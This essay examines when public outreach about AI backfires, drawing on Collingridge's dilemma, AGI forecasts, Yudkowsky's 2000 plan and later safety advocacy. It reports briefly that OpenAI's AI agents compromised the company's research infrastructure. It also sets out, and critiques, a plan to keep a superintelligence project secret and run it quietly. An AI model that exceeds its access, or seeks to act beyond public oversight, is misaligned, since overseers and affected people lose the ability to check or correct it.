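# When public outreach about AI backfires, and how opposition forms as a project nears completion

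## What is being asked, and for whom outreach could backfire

People who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and people who warn about it both have to decide how much to tell the public, and when. Talking about AI may help at one stage of its development and do harm at another.

A group of engineers might believe that its AI project is two years from completion, while few outsiders know how far along it is. The group could announce the project now and perhaps gain recruits, money and goodwill. Or it could keep quiet, reasoning that an announcement would give the public two years to stop the work. One AI project's planner argued in writing for keeping quiet in 2000, and people on both sides of the AI debate have argued over versions of that case since. The stakes are highest if the finished system would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual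 work at least as well as people.

### Telling, asking and objecting

"Telling the public" can mean outreach, disclosure or public engagement. Outreach is deliberate communication about AI to people outside the field, whether to win support or to warn. One of the group's founders would be doing outreach if she toured universities lecturing on what AI could do for medicine, without mentioning her own project. Disclosure means giving outsiders facts about a particular project, such as that it exists, how far along it is, or what went wrong. "We expect to finish in two years" is disclosure, even if the group tells only a regulator. Public engagement is two-way consultation in which the public can influence what happens. The group would be engaging the public if it convened a citizens' jury, a small panel of ordinary people who hear evidence and reach a view, and promised to change its plans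 if the jury objected.

*A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) draws a similar distinction, based on which way information flows. In communication, it flows from the sponsor to the public, and the sponsor has arranged to do little more than record any reply. In consultation, such as an opinion poll, it flows from the public to the sponsor without any dialogue. In participation, it flows both ways, and the discussion can change minds on either side. Rowe and Frewer call all three "public engagement", which is too broad a term for a question about timing, because a developer would want to prepare differently for each. A press release can alarm people who then find that nobody is listening, while a jury with real influence can tell the group to stop.

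Real documents mix these categories. In September 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published *Research acceleration*. The post does outreach by making a general case for informed public debate about AI. It also discloses that on 20 July the company found that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. The post told readers a good deal but gave them no say in what OpenAI did next.

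A member of the public who has heard of the group's project is aware of it. If she tells a pollster that nobody should build such a thing, she disapproves. Opposition is action meant to stop, delay or restrict a project, such as going to court with her neighbours to block its new data centre. Mobilisation is the step from holding an opinion to acting on it with others. Whether she takes that step depends partly on salience, which is how much the issue matters to her compared with other issues such as rents and schools. A developer can tolerate a lot of disapproval if it never leads to opposition, so a poll showing that most people dislike AI is not enough to show that anyone's outreach has backfired.

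### Counterproductive for what?

Outreach is counterproductive when it sets back a goal, so anyone who calls it that needs to say which goal they mean. For example, two people with different goals might both send the message "this system may be dangerous".

The first is a developer who is building advanced AI and wants the project finished. Developers do send this message. OpenAI wrote in its September post that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. Such candour may attract careful engineers, or persuade legislators to write rules the company can accept, such as the legal duty OpenAI wants for itself and its competitors to track such progress publicly. Either result would serve the developer, but the message backfires if legislators respond with a moratorium.

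Safety advocates warn about advanced AI and want it slowed, regulated or built differently. Many of them speak out because they want a moratorium, so for them outreach backfires in other ways. Investors might hear "dangerous" as "powerful" and put in more money. The danger might not appear when an advocate said it would, so that people ignore the next warning. Or the pressure might fall on the one company that publishes its problems while a more secretive competitor carries on. A developer might not mind any of these outcomes, and the secretive competitor would welcome them.

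A developer can hold both viewpoints. If it thinks its own project is the most careful in the field, it will regard a delay as bad for safety too, since a less careful competitor may finish first. This argument assumes that the opposition will slow competitors less, which is convenient for the developer to believe but might still be true.

Outreach can also aim to give the public an informed say in AI development, in which case opposition would not mean it had failed. OpenAI says it publishes because people everywhere should have a meaningful voice in how AI develops, and it adds that whether to proceed at all must depend partly on informed democratic choices. If the public reads the material, understands it and says no, the outreach has worked by that standard, even though it has gone badly wrong for a company that wants to build an automated AI researcher. People who claim that talking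 to the public about AI "backfires" have usually picked one of these standards without saying so.

### Three things that change with time

Advice to speak early, or to wait, conflates three measures of how early it is: how close the technology is, what the public already believes, and how partisan the issue has become. As the technology nears completion, outsiders have more to point to but less time to act, and the leverage of an active person, meaning how much one more such person changes the outcome, also shifts. A warning may form the opinion of people who don't have one, but it mostly confirms the views of people who have already made up their minds, or has no effect on them. Once a message sounds like one party's line, the other party's voters may reject it whatever its content.

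AI technology and the public's expectations of it do not change at the same rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compared answers that AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) gave nine months apart. They were asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The technology advanced over those months while the public's expectations hardly changed, so an advocate would have thought it late for outreach if they looked at the technology, but still early if they looked at what the public had absorbed.

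The distinction also limits what anyone can learn from AI's own history. If capability, public belief and partisanship all shift within the same few years, no one can safely attribute a rise in opposition to any one of them. Cases where one changes and the others stay roughly constant are more helpful. A wind farm goes from proposal to operation in a few years, often without much change in political parties' views on wind power, so evidence from such projects is worth taking seriously even though wind turbines have little in common with language models.

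### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known theory of when to control a technology comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Somebody must know about the harm, present or future, and people must still be able to change the technology enough to prevent it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can control the technology but do not know enough about its consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

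Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee leaded petrol or the scale of the air pollution that followed. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then cars were difficult to change. He called the early inability to foresee harm the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later difficulty of making changes the "control horn".

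Collingridge argued that late control is hard mainly because technologies become entrenched. They come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point to other obstacles he described, including competition that narrows the options people consider, experts who are dogmatic about a favoured design, and scale. The signs of scale he listed were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He had nuclear power in mind, among other things, but the data centres behind advanced AI fit the description fairly well. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political obstacle, the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

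The dilemma is discouraging for a safety advocate, who has the most leverage when there is the least evidence to persuade anyone with. The same argument can reassure a developer, since a technology is harder to dislodge once it is entrenched. It seems to follow that the developer's risk from opposition falls over time, whereas the group with two years to go fears that it will rise.

Collingridge called a technology "late" once society depended on it, which resolves much of the conflict. The motor car was finished and on sale in 1908, but it was still early in his sense because cities, jobs and supply chains did not yet depend on it. A project two years short of completion is earlier still. So when a project is nearly finished, outsiders may begin to see what it would do while hardly anyone relies on it. Opposition at that stage would be comparatively well informed and comparatively easy to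 act on. We would need evidence beyond the dilemma itself to know whether opposition does form then.

Croy objects that Collingridge wrote as though prediction were either possible or not, when it comes in degrees. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the petrol car, and most technologies are somewhere in between. Advanced AI has predecessors too. When OpenAI's agents compromised its infrastructure in July 2026, outsiders learned something about what later agents might do without having to wait for them.

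Collingridge's own remedy was to make decisions corrigible, so that people can discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. An advocate could borrow this and campaign early for the means to halt or alter a system later, instead of for a ban on harms that nobody can yet describe. Croy replies that corrigibility costs money, and nobody can say how much of it is worth buying without estimating how bad the mistakes will be, which brings back a smaller version of the prediction problem. Some safety advocates would say that the scheme fails altogether for AGI, because the first serious mistake might be impossible to correct. If they are right, there is no late stage in which to learn, and the case for warning before the evidence is in becomes much stronger.

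A more common response is to involve the public early, or "upstream". Genus and Stirling report the criticism that such exercises have stayed marginal and that the key commitments are made elsewhere, often even earlier. Early outreach is still communication rather than engagement if the public can no longer influence the decisions.

### How near completion is AI?

All of this supposes that someone can say when a project is nearly complete. For AI, informed people disagree by decades.

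OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eighteen months after that announcement, so the group with two years to go is plausible. But OpenAI was measuring its own product, and it reported in the same post that over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

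The company's November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that the agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

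By contrast, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from different definitions. The institute's AGI must be on sale, beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times what the human labour would. An automated AI researcher could exist for years before any system met that definition. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures, whose forecasters expect faster progress, uses a different milestone, an "Automated Coder", which is reached when the leading AI company would rather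 dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Definitions probably do not account for the whole gap. The experts also seem to have been cautious about the near term. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best system would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model measured at 3.1 hours appeared while the survey was still open.

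The expected dates also change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI Futures moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Anyone relying on these forecasts to stop talking two years before AGI would have had to keep changing their planned stopping date.

A wind farm has a site, neighbours and a start date. An AI developer has offices in one place, data centres in several others and customers everywhere, and it releases one version after another, so someone has to choose which version counts as "completion". People's beliefs about how soon completion will come can therefore differ from how soon it actually will. The time actually left determines how much opponents can still change, while the time they believe is left determines whether they see any reason to hurry. If the public shares the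 median expert's view that completion is a generation away, it may do nothing, even if OpenAI turns out to be right about 2028. It may also organise against a system that is still decades away because it believes OpenAI.

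## The developer's case for staying quiet

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded a research institute later that year, argued for keeping quiet. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described how a small group could create an intelligence greater than any human's, an event he called the Singularity, and how the group should deal with people who might help or object. He announced the plan on a mailing list on 1 January 2000, giving a target date of 2010.

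The machine would be a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person at first but able to improve its own design. Each improvement would make it better at designing, so it could improve itself again, until it surpassed human ability. He expected the last part of this process to be quick, because he saw no reason for a self-improving machine to level off at human intelligence in particular. This was partly a guess. He took the predicted course of improvement from his own *Singularity Analysis* (1998), subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses".

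The advice on publicity depends on that guess. If a machine passes from well below human intelligence to well above it in a short time, the public has little time to observe a human-level machine. If the machine got stuck at about human level, which he thought unlikely, the group would have to "grit our teeth, go public" and hope for the best.

He also thought that nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule, would lead to weapons that could kill everyone. He gave it an even chance of arriving by 2010, and expected AI to take until about 2020 without extra effort. He therefore wanted to speed up AI so that a superintelligent machine would arrive first and could prevent the catastrophe. A developer who believes this will think that if protesters delay the project for long enough, everyone may die.

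### Recruits first, the public last

In 2000, Yudkowsky knew of no group that directly opposed the project. He wanted publicity to win supporters for the project without creating opponents, so he divided it into three stages, each with a wider audience than the last.

The group would first recruit essential people, namely founders, funders, writers and exceptionally good programmers. It would reach them through outlets such as Slashdot, a news site for programmers, and the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. He guessed that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one useful helper, though readers already comfortable with futuristic ideas might produce helpers at ten times that rate. *LIST: Singularitarians*, the announcement of a mailing list for supporters, describes this sort of recruiting. The organiser restricted membership and hoped to bring together internet tycoons and enthusiasts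 who had no money.

Once it had a reputable institute behind it, the group would try to win over Silicon Valley as a whole through articles in magazines such as *Wired* and support from respected figures such as Eric S. Raymond, an advocate of open-source software.

The group would turn to the general public only after that, if at all. Yudkowsky would do so only when it became necessary, or when the group was sure it could withstand a public dispute. Waiting until a dispute had broken out would concede the initiative to the group's opponents. But if the group could get all the way to the Singularity without AI becoming a matter of public policy, he said, "I think maybe we should". As a compromise, he proposed watching the press. Once the idea became popular among technology enthusiasts, mainstream journalists would eventually notice, and at that point the group should move first with mild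 and favourable material. It should hold back the more alarming ideas until they were certain to come out anyway.

The group would speak to the public when it attracted attention, whatever the date. The plan does not call for developers to talk freely for years and then fall silent with two years to go. The audience grows as the work proceeds, and the public comes last because it can interfere and has little to offer. Yudkowsky did not expect to need the public's money, since even charities that solicit small donations typically get 80% of their funds from a few large donors.

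Yudkowsky wanted technical readers to talk about his work. In May 2000, when he published his account of how to build a seed AI, his announcement included the instruction "Tell your friends". He limited outreach according to the audience, and he meant to keep nearly everyone from knowing when the final run was about to begin.

### Telling part of the truth

In the public stage, Yudkowsky wrote, the group had to break the news of "the impending end of life as we know it" while provoking as few opponents as possible. He proposed introducing the subject in steps. Newcomers would get "first-step" documents, such as magazine articles and television interviews. Readers who wanted more would follow a link to second-step pages, and the technical material would come after those. An introductory text had to be simple and innocuous enough that a reader who repeated only the highlights, in the wrong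 order, would not start a panic.

He judged how much a reader could take using "shock levels", a scale from 0 to 4 of the future technologies a person can contemplate calmly. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* invited readers to find their level and noted that careful wording could move people up the scale. Writers were to avoid jumps of more than two levels. For a reader at level 1 or 2, they could mention AI and nanotechnology but not godlike intelligences. They could say nobody can predict what enhanced minds would do, but not that each enhancement would speed up the next.

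The scale helps least with the general public, the audience that worried him most. He conceded that a writer can say little about the Singularity to anyone below level 3, so the public might simply have to jump three levels. He also observed that future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad. A commenter on *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a former Singularitarian, pointed out that the levels measure which ideas a person is comfortable discussing, not what the person believes. Someone at level 4 could consider the whole project calmly and still conclude that the police should stop it.

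Yudkowsky thought that a mild account still had to be honest. His rule, "Invariance under the whole story", set two tests for a partial account. Someone who went on to read everything should not feel that the introduction had been a lie, and the writer should not assert anything he did not believe or appeal to an emotion he would not act on himself. For example, a writer who expects superintelligent machines to rebuild the solar system may stay vague about how they will help, so that readers picture whatever they can, but he may not describe a future he does not believe in, where slightly cleverer humans make useful discoveries. Yudkowsky acknowledged that journalists traditionally regard such partial presentation as a form of lying, but he thought the web had changed matters because a printed article could now give the address of the full account.

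The rule forbids writers from getting a reader attached to the promise of the Singularity and then using that attachment to persuade her that there are no risks. But it lets them vary the scale of what they describe, and people often need to know the scale before deciding whether to object. For example, "AI carries risks" is true both of a system that might wrongly refuse someone a loan and of one that might kill everybody.

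The whole story also includes the publicity strategy. A reader might like a mild article about AI, then learn two years later that its authors kept it mild to stop her from objecting before they finished their project. Even if every sentence in the article was true, she would have good reason to feel deceived. If so, the article fails the test that Yudkowsky set for it.

### The final run

Yudkowsky's first idea for the end of the project was to carry it out in public but make it look routine. In a half-playful email of October 1999, *The next 100 months*, he imagined a monthly event at which people worldwide donated their computers' spare capacity to a charity. In January 2008 the charity would be his institute. It would announce that it was testing an AI, in a technical press release that avoided the word "Singularity". An invented protest group would denounce the institute, as usual, and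 the newspapers would hardly cover it. The program would begin to rewrite itself at nine in the morning, and everything would be over by two in the afternoon, with "No time to panic".

By the time he published the plan, Yudkowsky had dropped the idea of running the program across the internet. One of his main reasons was that the public or governments would likely oppose it, since a program running on everyone's computers would have been a tempting target for protest and regulation. He also thought too many things could go wrong. Instead, the group would quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps a couple of million dollars. If the program succeeded, it would develop nanotechnology in a small laboratory, probably within days. The resulting machines would spread unseen, and the public would find out only once there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons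 and shut down riots.

In a companion text, *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) explains that he was trying to avoid "a madhouse" in which everyone who took the event seriously would try to affect it. He predicted this would happen if the event occurred in public and took any time at all.

For the very end of the project, though, Yudkowsky worried most about insiders. He described a nightmare in which the seed AI is ready and the engineers inform the institute's board of directors. The board consists of donors who thought the Singularity sounded exciting but never came to terms with it. Now that it is real, they lose their nerve or start demanding changes to the AI's design. He proposed filling most of the board with committed people and letting the engineers leave with the code if the board interfered. To make leaving practical, he wanted the institute to publish its accounts,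 salaries and almost everything else, arguing that secrecy usually benefits only those who hold the secret.

This is an odd thing to pair with a quiet final run, and the nightmare does not fit the usual case for quiet very well. These directors have known about the project for years and have paid for it. They turn against it because completion is suddenly close. If opposition forms that way, a developer should worry less about how many people have heard of AI than about how many know that completion is near.

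### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky did not write his case out as a formal argument, and he hedged most parts of it. Rebuilt in its strongest general form, it would run as follows:

1. The more people know about the project, the more opposition it will meet.
2. Opposition that forms when the project is nearly finished can still stop it.
3. The developers can keep the project quiet until it is finished.
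4. Finishing it is good for everyone, including the people who would have opposed it.

Therefore the developers should keep quiet as completion approaches, and they wrong nobody by doing so.

Without the claim that finishing is good for everyone, any business with something to hide could use the same argument. A factory that empties its tanks into the river at night may be right that its neighbours would object, that they could shut it down, and that they won't find out. Those are prudent reasons for the factory to stay quiet, but they don't show that its silence is permissible.

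Yudkowsky himself doubted that silence could be kept. In the plan's section on spreading ideas, he lists what the easiest and safest path would require: rich supporters, willing programmers, computer vendors who believe in the project or look the other way, politicians who do not interfere, no television fad, and technophobes busy with something else. He asks whether this path is possible and answers "Probably not". He argues that the idea of the Singularity is too powerful to stay among enthusiasts, and that "if we don't spread it, someone else will".

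This concession considerably weakens the case for staying quiet. If the public will hear about the Singularity anyway, silent developers only let somebody else start the conversation. Yudkowsky drew much the same conclusion. He argued that because hostile ideas were bound to appear, the group should spread favourable ones first, prepare replies, make the favourable ideas spread faster, or alter the hostile ideas so that people who held them did not act on them. All of these are arguments for outreach before there is any opposition.

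A developer could reply that discussing the idea of AI is different from disclosing a project's progress. Anyone can tell the public that machines may one day outgrow us, but only an insider can say that a particular group will start its final run on Tuesday. This is a fair reply, and it supports a narrower policy of talking about AI in general while keeping quiet about progress. But staff, donors, volunteers and the company that rents out the supercomputer would all have to keep the secret. One of the plan's own rules for strategists is to assume that, in any large group of people, at least one will do the thing you are worried about.

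The plan was not much of a secret. Two days after its release, a subscriber to the mailing list quoted the passage about keeping the Singularity quiet, and Yudkowsky's reply corrected a misprint in that passage. By August 2000 he had found an organisation, the Turning Point Project, that specifically opposed AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. In a post headed *Re: Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again*, he could not decide whether technologists should now work quietly or whether, since their opponents already knew about them, they could make as much noise as they liked.

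If secrecy fails, people learn about the project late and from someone other than the developers. The developers therefore also need to know whether these people object more strongly than people who heard early.

In a reply of 2 January 2000, Yudkowsky called it a "simple common-sense fact" that the movement would run into opposition. That is plausible, but the case for staying quiet rests on a stronger premise, that opposition rises as more people learn of the project. Awareness also produces supporters, one per thousand readers if his guess is right, and a developer has to weigh the supporters against the opponents.

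His own writing gives two reasons to doubt the premise. He thought most people were starved of the belief that anyone can solve the world's problems, and that an idealistic message could therefore beat technophobia "hands-down". Developers who believed that would have little reason to put off talking to the public. In the story from his 1999 email, the protests fail because the institute has been announcing tests for years and the public has stopped caring. Common sense is compatible with opposition either growing or fading as a project nears completion, so the premise needs evidence about how people have responded to new technologies.

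Yudkowsky's plan is mixed on whether late opposition could stop the project. He considered a complete and enforceable ban on AI research unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He expected smaller obstacles, such as a ban on government funding or a legal duty to disclose. In case of something worse, he said the group should keep copies of its work abroad and be ready to move to Australia or China, or to continue underground with anonymous programmers and encrypted code. The better these preparations were, the less the group had to fear from the public, and the weaker its reason for keeping quiet. He could answer that, in a race against nanotechnology, delay alone was enough to ruin everything. But then the case for keeping quiet depends on a deadline that an ordinary developer may not have.

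If a project's final stage takes only five hours, nobody has time to organise a campaign during it. Opponents have to act beforehand, when the machine is still less intelligent than a person and there may be nothing alarming to show people, so they would need to know that the end was near. Such a project is vulnerable to a leak about its progress, but much less so to a general discussion of AI. When the final stage is slower, as with a plant that takes years to build or an AI that the company releases in successive versions, outsiders can see it coming, and we can look for evidence of how they respond.

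### Good for everyone

Yudkowsky thought success would be good, partly by comparison with nanotechnological war and partly because he hoped and expected that the Singularity would end death. About 150,000 people die each day. If he was right on both counts, even a week's delay would be appalling, and most people who had opposed the project would later be grateful that they had failed.

The plan assumes that the machine will behave well. It leaves decisions about the machine's design to whoever understands it best, on the theory that such a person is unlikely to do anything obviously suicidal. That gives some protection against recklessness but none against an honest mistake. *The Singularitarian Principles* states the risk more frankly. In it, Yudkowsky accepted that superintelligent machines might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity, in which case "we get broken up into spare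 atoms", and added that the machines might be right and we wrong. Few members of the public would probably count that outcome as a success.

Other people in his circle were uneasy. One subscriber to the mailing list admitted, in a message headed *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, that the approach of a Singularity frightened him and that he would probably lobby to prevent or delay it if he saw a workable way. The critic J. Hughes complained that members of the list generally dismissed catastrophic risks as easy to fix or as acceptable given the rewards. Yudkowsky quoted the complaint in a January 2002 reply and objected to Hughes's description of the Singularity as a "millennial apocalyptic" belief.

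This premise matters most, because if it is false, the argument supports the opposite conclusion. If the machine would in fact kill people, opposition is a safeguard, and developers are more dangerous the more effectively they keep quiet. A developer who relies on the premise has to be very confident in it, but keeping quiet excludes the outsiders who have the best reason to check it and are most likely to notice a mistake.

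The 2010 deadline shows how easily such confidence can go wrong. The year passed without a seed AI or a nanotechnological war. If the group had overridden the public to win that race, it would have done so to escape a danger that did not arrive when the group expected.

Even if the outcome were good, the question of consent would remain. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He wrote that if the design of the machine were a political question, the government and every television commentator could claim a say, and people could ask who had given his group the power to decide humanity's fate. He concluded that it had better remain an engineering question. But calling the decision "engineering" does not change who has to live with the result, and it seems reasonable for those people to ask who gave his group that power.

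### How Yudkowsky came to warn the public

Much of the plan lasted less than a year. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, and by 1 September, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, large parts of the document were labelled obsolete. According to the note at the top, a seed AI now seemed to need fewer resources, so a private team might build it without first creating an AI industry, and the institute no longer intended to publish its code during development. The note does not single out the advice on publicity, and it keeps the old strategy as a fallback. If anything, a small private team would have found it easier to keep quiet than a movement of volunteers.

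The more important change was in whether Yudkowsky expected success to be good. In the April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, he recalled once being sure that a superintelligent machine would be supremely ethical, in a way that humans would recognise as kindness. He still thought it "probably true" that the machine would be supremely ethical, but he now marked the kindness "unknown". Two months later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features needed to produce a benevolent AI, treating benevolence as something that engineers had to build in and could fail to achieve.

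If so, what other developers do matters a great deal. The institute therefore began to "evangelize" for friendly AI among other AI projects, as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* reported. This was outreach to developers rather than a public warning. Yudkowsky later explained the concern on his own website, arguing that a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with, so the goals of the first such mind may determine the future. On the same page, he describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete", which includes the whole plan.

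In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky was still guessing that seed AI would take off around 2008 or 2010. The entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous collection of failed predictions, records that guess and says that he later turned his institute from building AI to warning about it. By 2023 he was addressing the general public directly. According to the You On AI Field Guide's entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he called in a *TIME* essay for a complete and indefinite halt to developing advanced AI.

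He could have changed his position this way without changing his mind about the public. Someone who believes that awareness leads to opposition, and that opposition can stop a project even at a late stage, has a reason to keep quiet while he thinks the project will save everyone. Once he thinks it will kill them, the same two beliefs give him a reason to write for *TIME*.

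## When safety advocates should speak

Yudkowsky changed his mind, but safety advocates who share his fears still disagree about when to warn the public, how blunt to be, and whether to organise supporters before alarming them. Their goals also differ, with some hoping that legislators will pass particular rules and others glad to see the whole AI field lose its funding and recruits. A warning that serves one goal may undermine the other.

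### Too early

Advocates attracted wide attention in 2023. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

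Some advocates worried that this success had come too soon. They thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. If so, the public would hear warnings of extinction for years while nothing of the kind happened. Suppose a minister says in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By 2028 AI has cost some people their jobs and helped others cheat in exams, but it has not caused a catastrophe. The minister looks foolish and will not want to repeat the warning, even though the danger might be starting to become acute just then and advocates might need her most.

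The people who raised this worry still wanted advocates to speak, but to admit that nobody knows the date, that it may well be decades off, and that some decisions have to come early anyway. A warning that "it could happen within ten years or take thirty, and the rules will take ten years to write" is much harder to discredit than "AI will kill us by 2030," but journalists have little use for it.

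A good reply to the worry about crying wolf is that warnings look false when little happens for years afterward, which is unlikely with AI. If AI is going to be dangerous in 2043, it will probably be doing remarkable things by 2033, so people will regard the warnings as early rather than silly. But remarkable AI need not be alarming, and people who have had ten years of useful and apparently harmless AI may conclude that the worriers nearly deprived them of something good.

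Events since 2023 partly support both sides. Attention did fade. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) describes people moving on from talk of extinction to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Six months later, the heads of leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace, and Congress had a bill to ban superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. The 2023 warnings evidently had not made the subject unmentionable. They also had not split the public along party lines, which advocates had also feared. After the November 2026 elections, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who is himself a safety advocate, reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democratic and Republican voters had similar and remarkably negative feelings about AI.

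An early warning can also do harm because people believe it, and careful wording about dates doesn't prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of extinction by AI to the *New York Times* bestseller list. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, says the book also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Readers who accept the warning may set out to build AI before less careful developers do. This harm is probably greatest early on, when there are few companies and one more makes a large difference.

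### Too strange

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), by a graduate student in mathematics, argued that advocates who make unbelievable-sounding claims can leave the world in more danger than if they had kept quiet. A listener who finds a claim absurd thinks less of the speaker and of whatever cause the speaker represents. People who never heard the claim then avoid the cause too, because they don't want its reputation to damage theirs. The argument holds even if the claim is true, as long as listeners cannot check it.

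The student's main example was Yudkowsky. When asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him, Yudkowsky had named one colleague who would take charge and another who would look for his successor, adding that "at present I don't know of any other person who could do that". The student thought outsiders would hear this as a bid for status. He believed that donations to Yudkowsky's institute were, on balance, making extinction more likely, and proposed that donors withhold money until its staff became more careful.

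The student had little evidence beyond his own acquaintances, most of whom did not find Yudkowsky credible if they had heard of him. Another advocate, Carl Shulman, accepted that the institute had done some damage to the cause but thought it had done more good. A senior figure at the institute replied, as the student understood him, that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be much help. That is a poor answer if the cause needs voters and legislators, whose support matters whether or not they are rational. In 2014 the student added a note saying he had based his view on an unrepresentative picture of the institute. He still thought the concerns were legitimate, but less important than he had supposed.

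The objection has weakened with time, because what sounds absurd depends partly on who else is saying it. In 2010 an advocate could cite few famous names. In July 2023, YouGov showed 1,001 American voters the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and 70% agreed with it. A 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates found only about 40% agreement, so the claim had not become respectable everywhere, and agreeing with a survey statement doesn't commit anyone to anything. Still, a cause that odd speakers had permanently discredited would be unlikely to get 70% agreement. Advocates who waited for respectable company did benefit, but they relied on less patient people to keep the subject alive in the meantime.

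### Speaking plainly

By 2025 Yudkowsky's institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had concluded that too many advocates were still too timid about the danger of AI. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, its president, Nate Soares, argued that listeners notice embarrassment, so an advocate who treats the danger of extinction as shameful to mention teaches them to dismiss it. He recalled a dinner at which his colleagues, trying to be tactful, told an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

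Soares's other evidence came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledged that this evidence was selective. Famous strangers seldom replied, most people working in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so publicly. It is also easier to endorse a book than to vote for what it recommends. The book was already on the *New York Times* bestseller list when Yascha Mounk interviewed Soares about it.

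Soares and a friend also disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill that, by Soares's summary, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. The friend, who had helped to draft the bill, thought that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares thought the bill had been too mild to make sense, because people who really believed that everyone might die would ask for more than paperwork. He pointed out that Senator Ted Cruz had attacked AI regulation for helping China, and J.D. Vance for protecting big companies from competitors. Neither man was arguing about extinction, and Soares inferred that they had not understood it to be the issue.

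He conceded that the veto was consistent with both views. A critic might add that a tougher bill would have united the same opponents against it. Perhaps none of them would have changed sides. Someone who sides with Soares can accept that and still prefer the blunter bill, because it would have taught legislators what the argument was about even as it lost. They would be judging the bill as outreach, while the friend was judging it as legislation.

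The friend became more sympathetic as the endorsements came in, but noted that even if courage worked in 2025, that does not show it would have worked in 2023. AI had improved a great deal in between. If officials were more willing to listen because they had used the new systems, they might have been just as receptive to gentler advocates. Soares described the book as an attempt to use a possible window of opportunity, which suggests he thought timing mattered as well as candour.

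### Extinction and everyday harms

Other people have wanted talk of extinction to stop because it might distract from other problems. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the editorial was right, safety advocates were drawing concern away from biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the line in order to dispute it.

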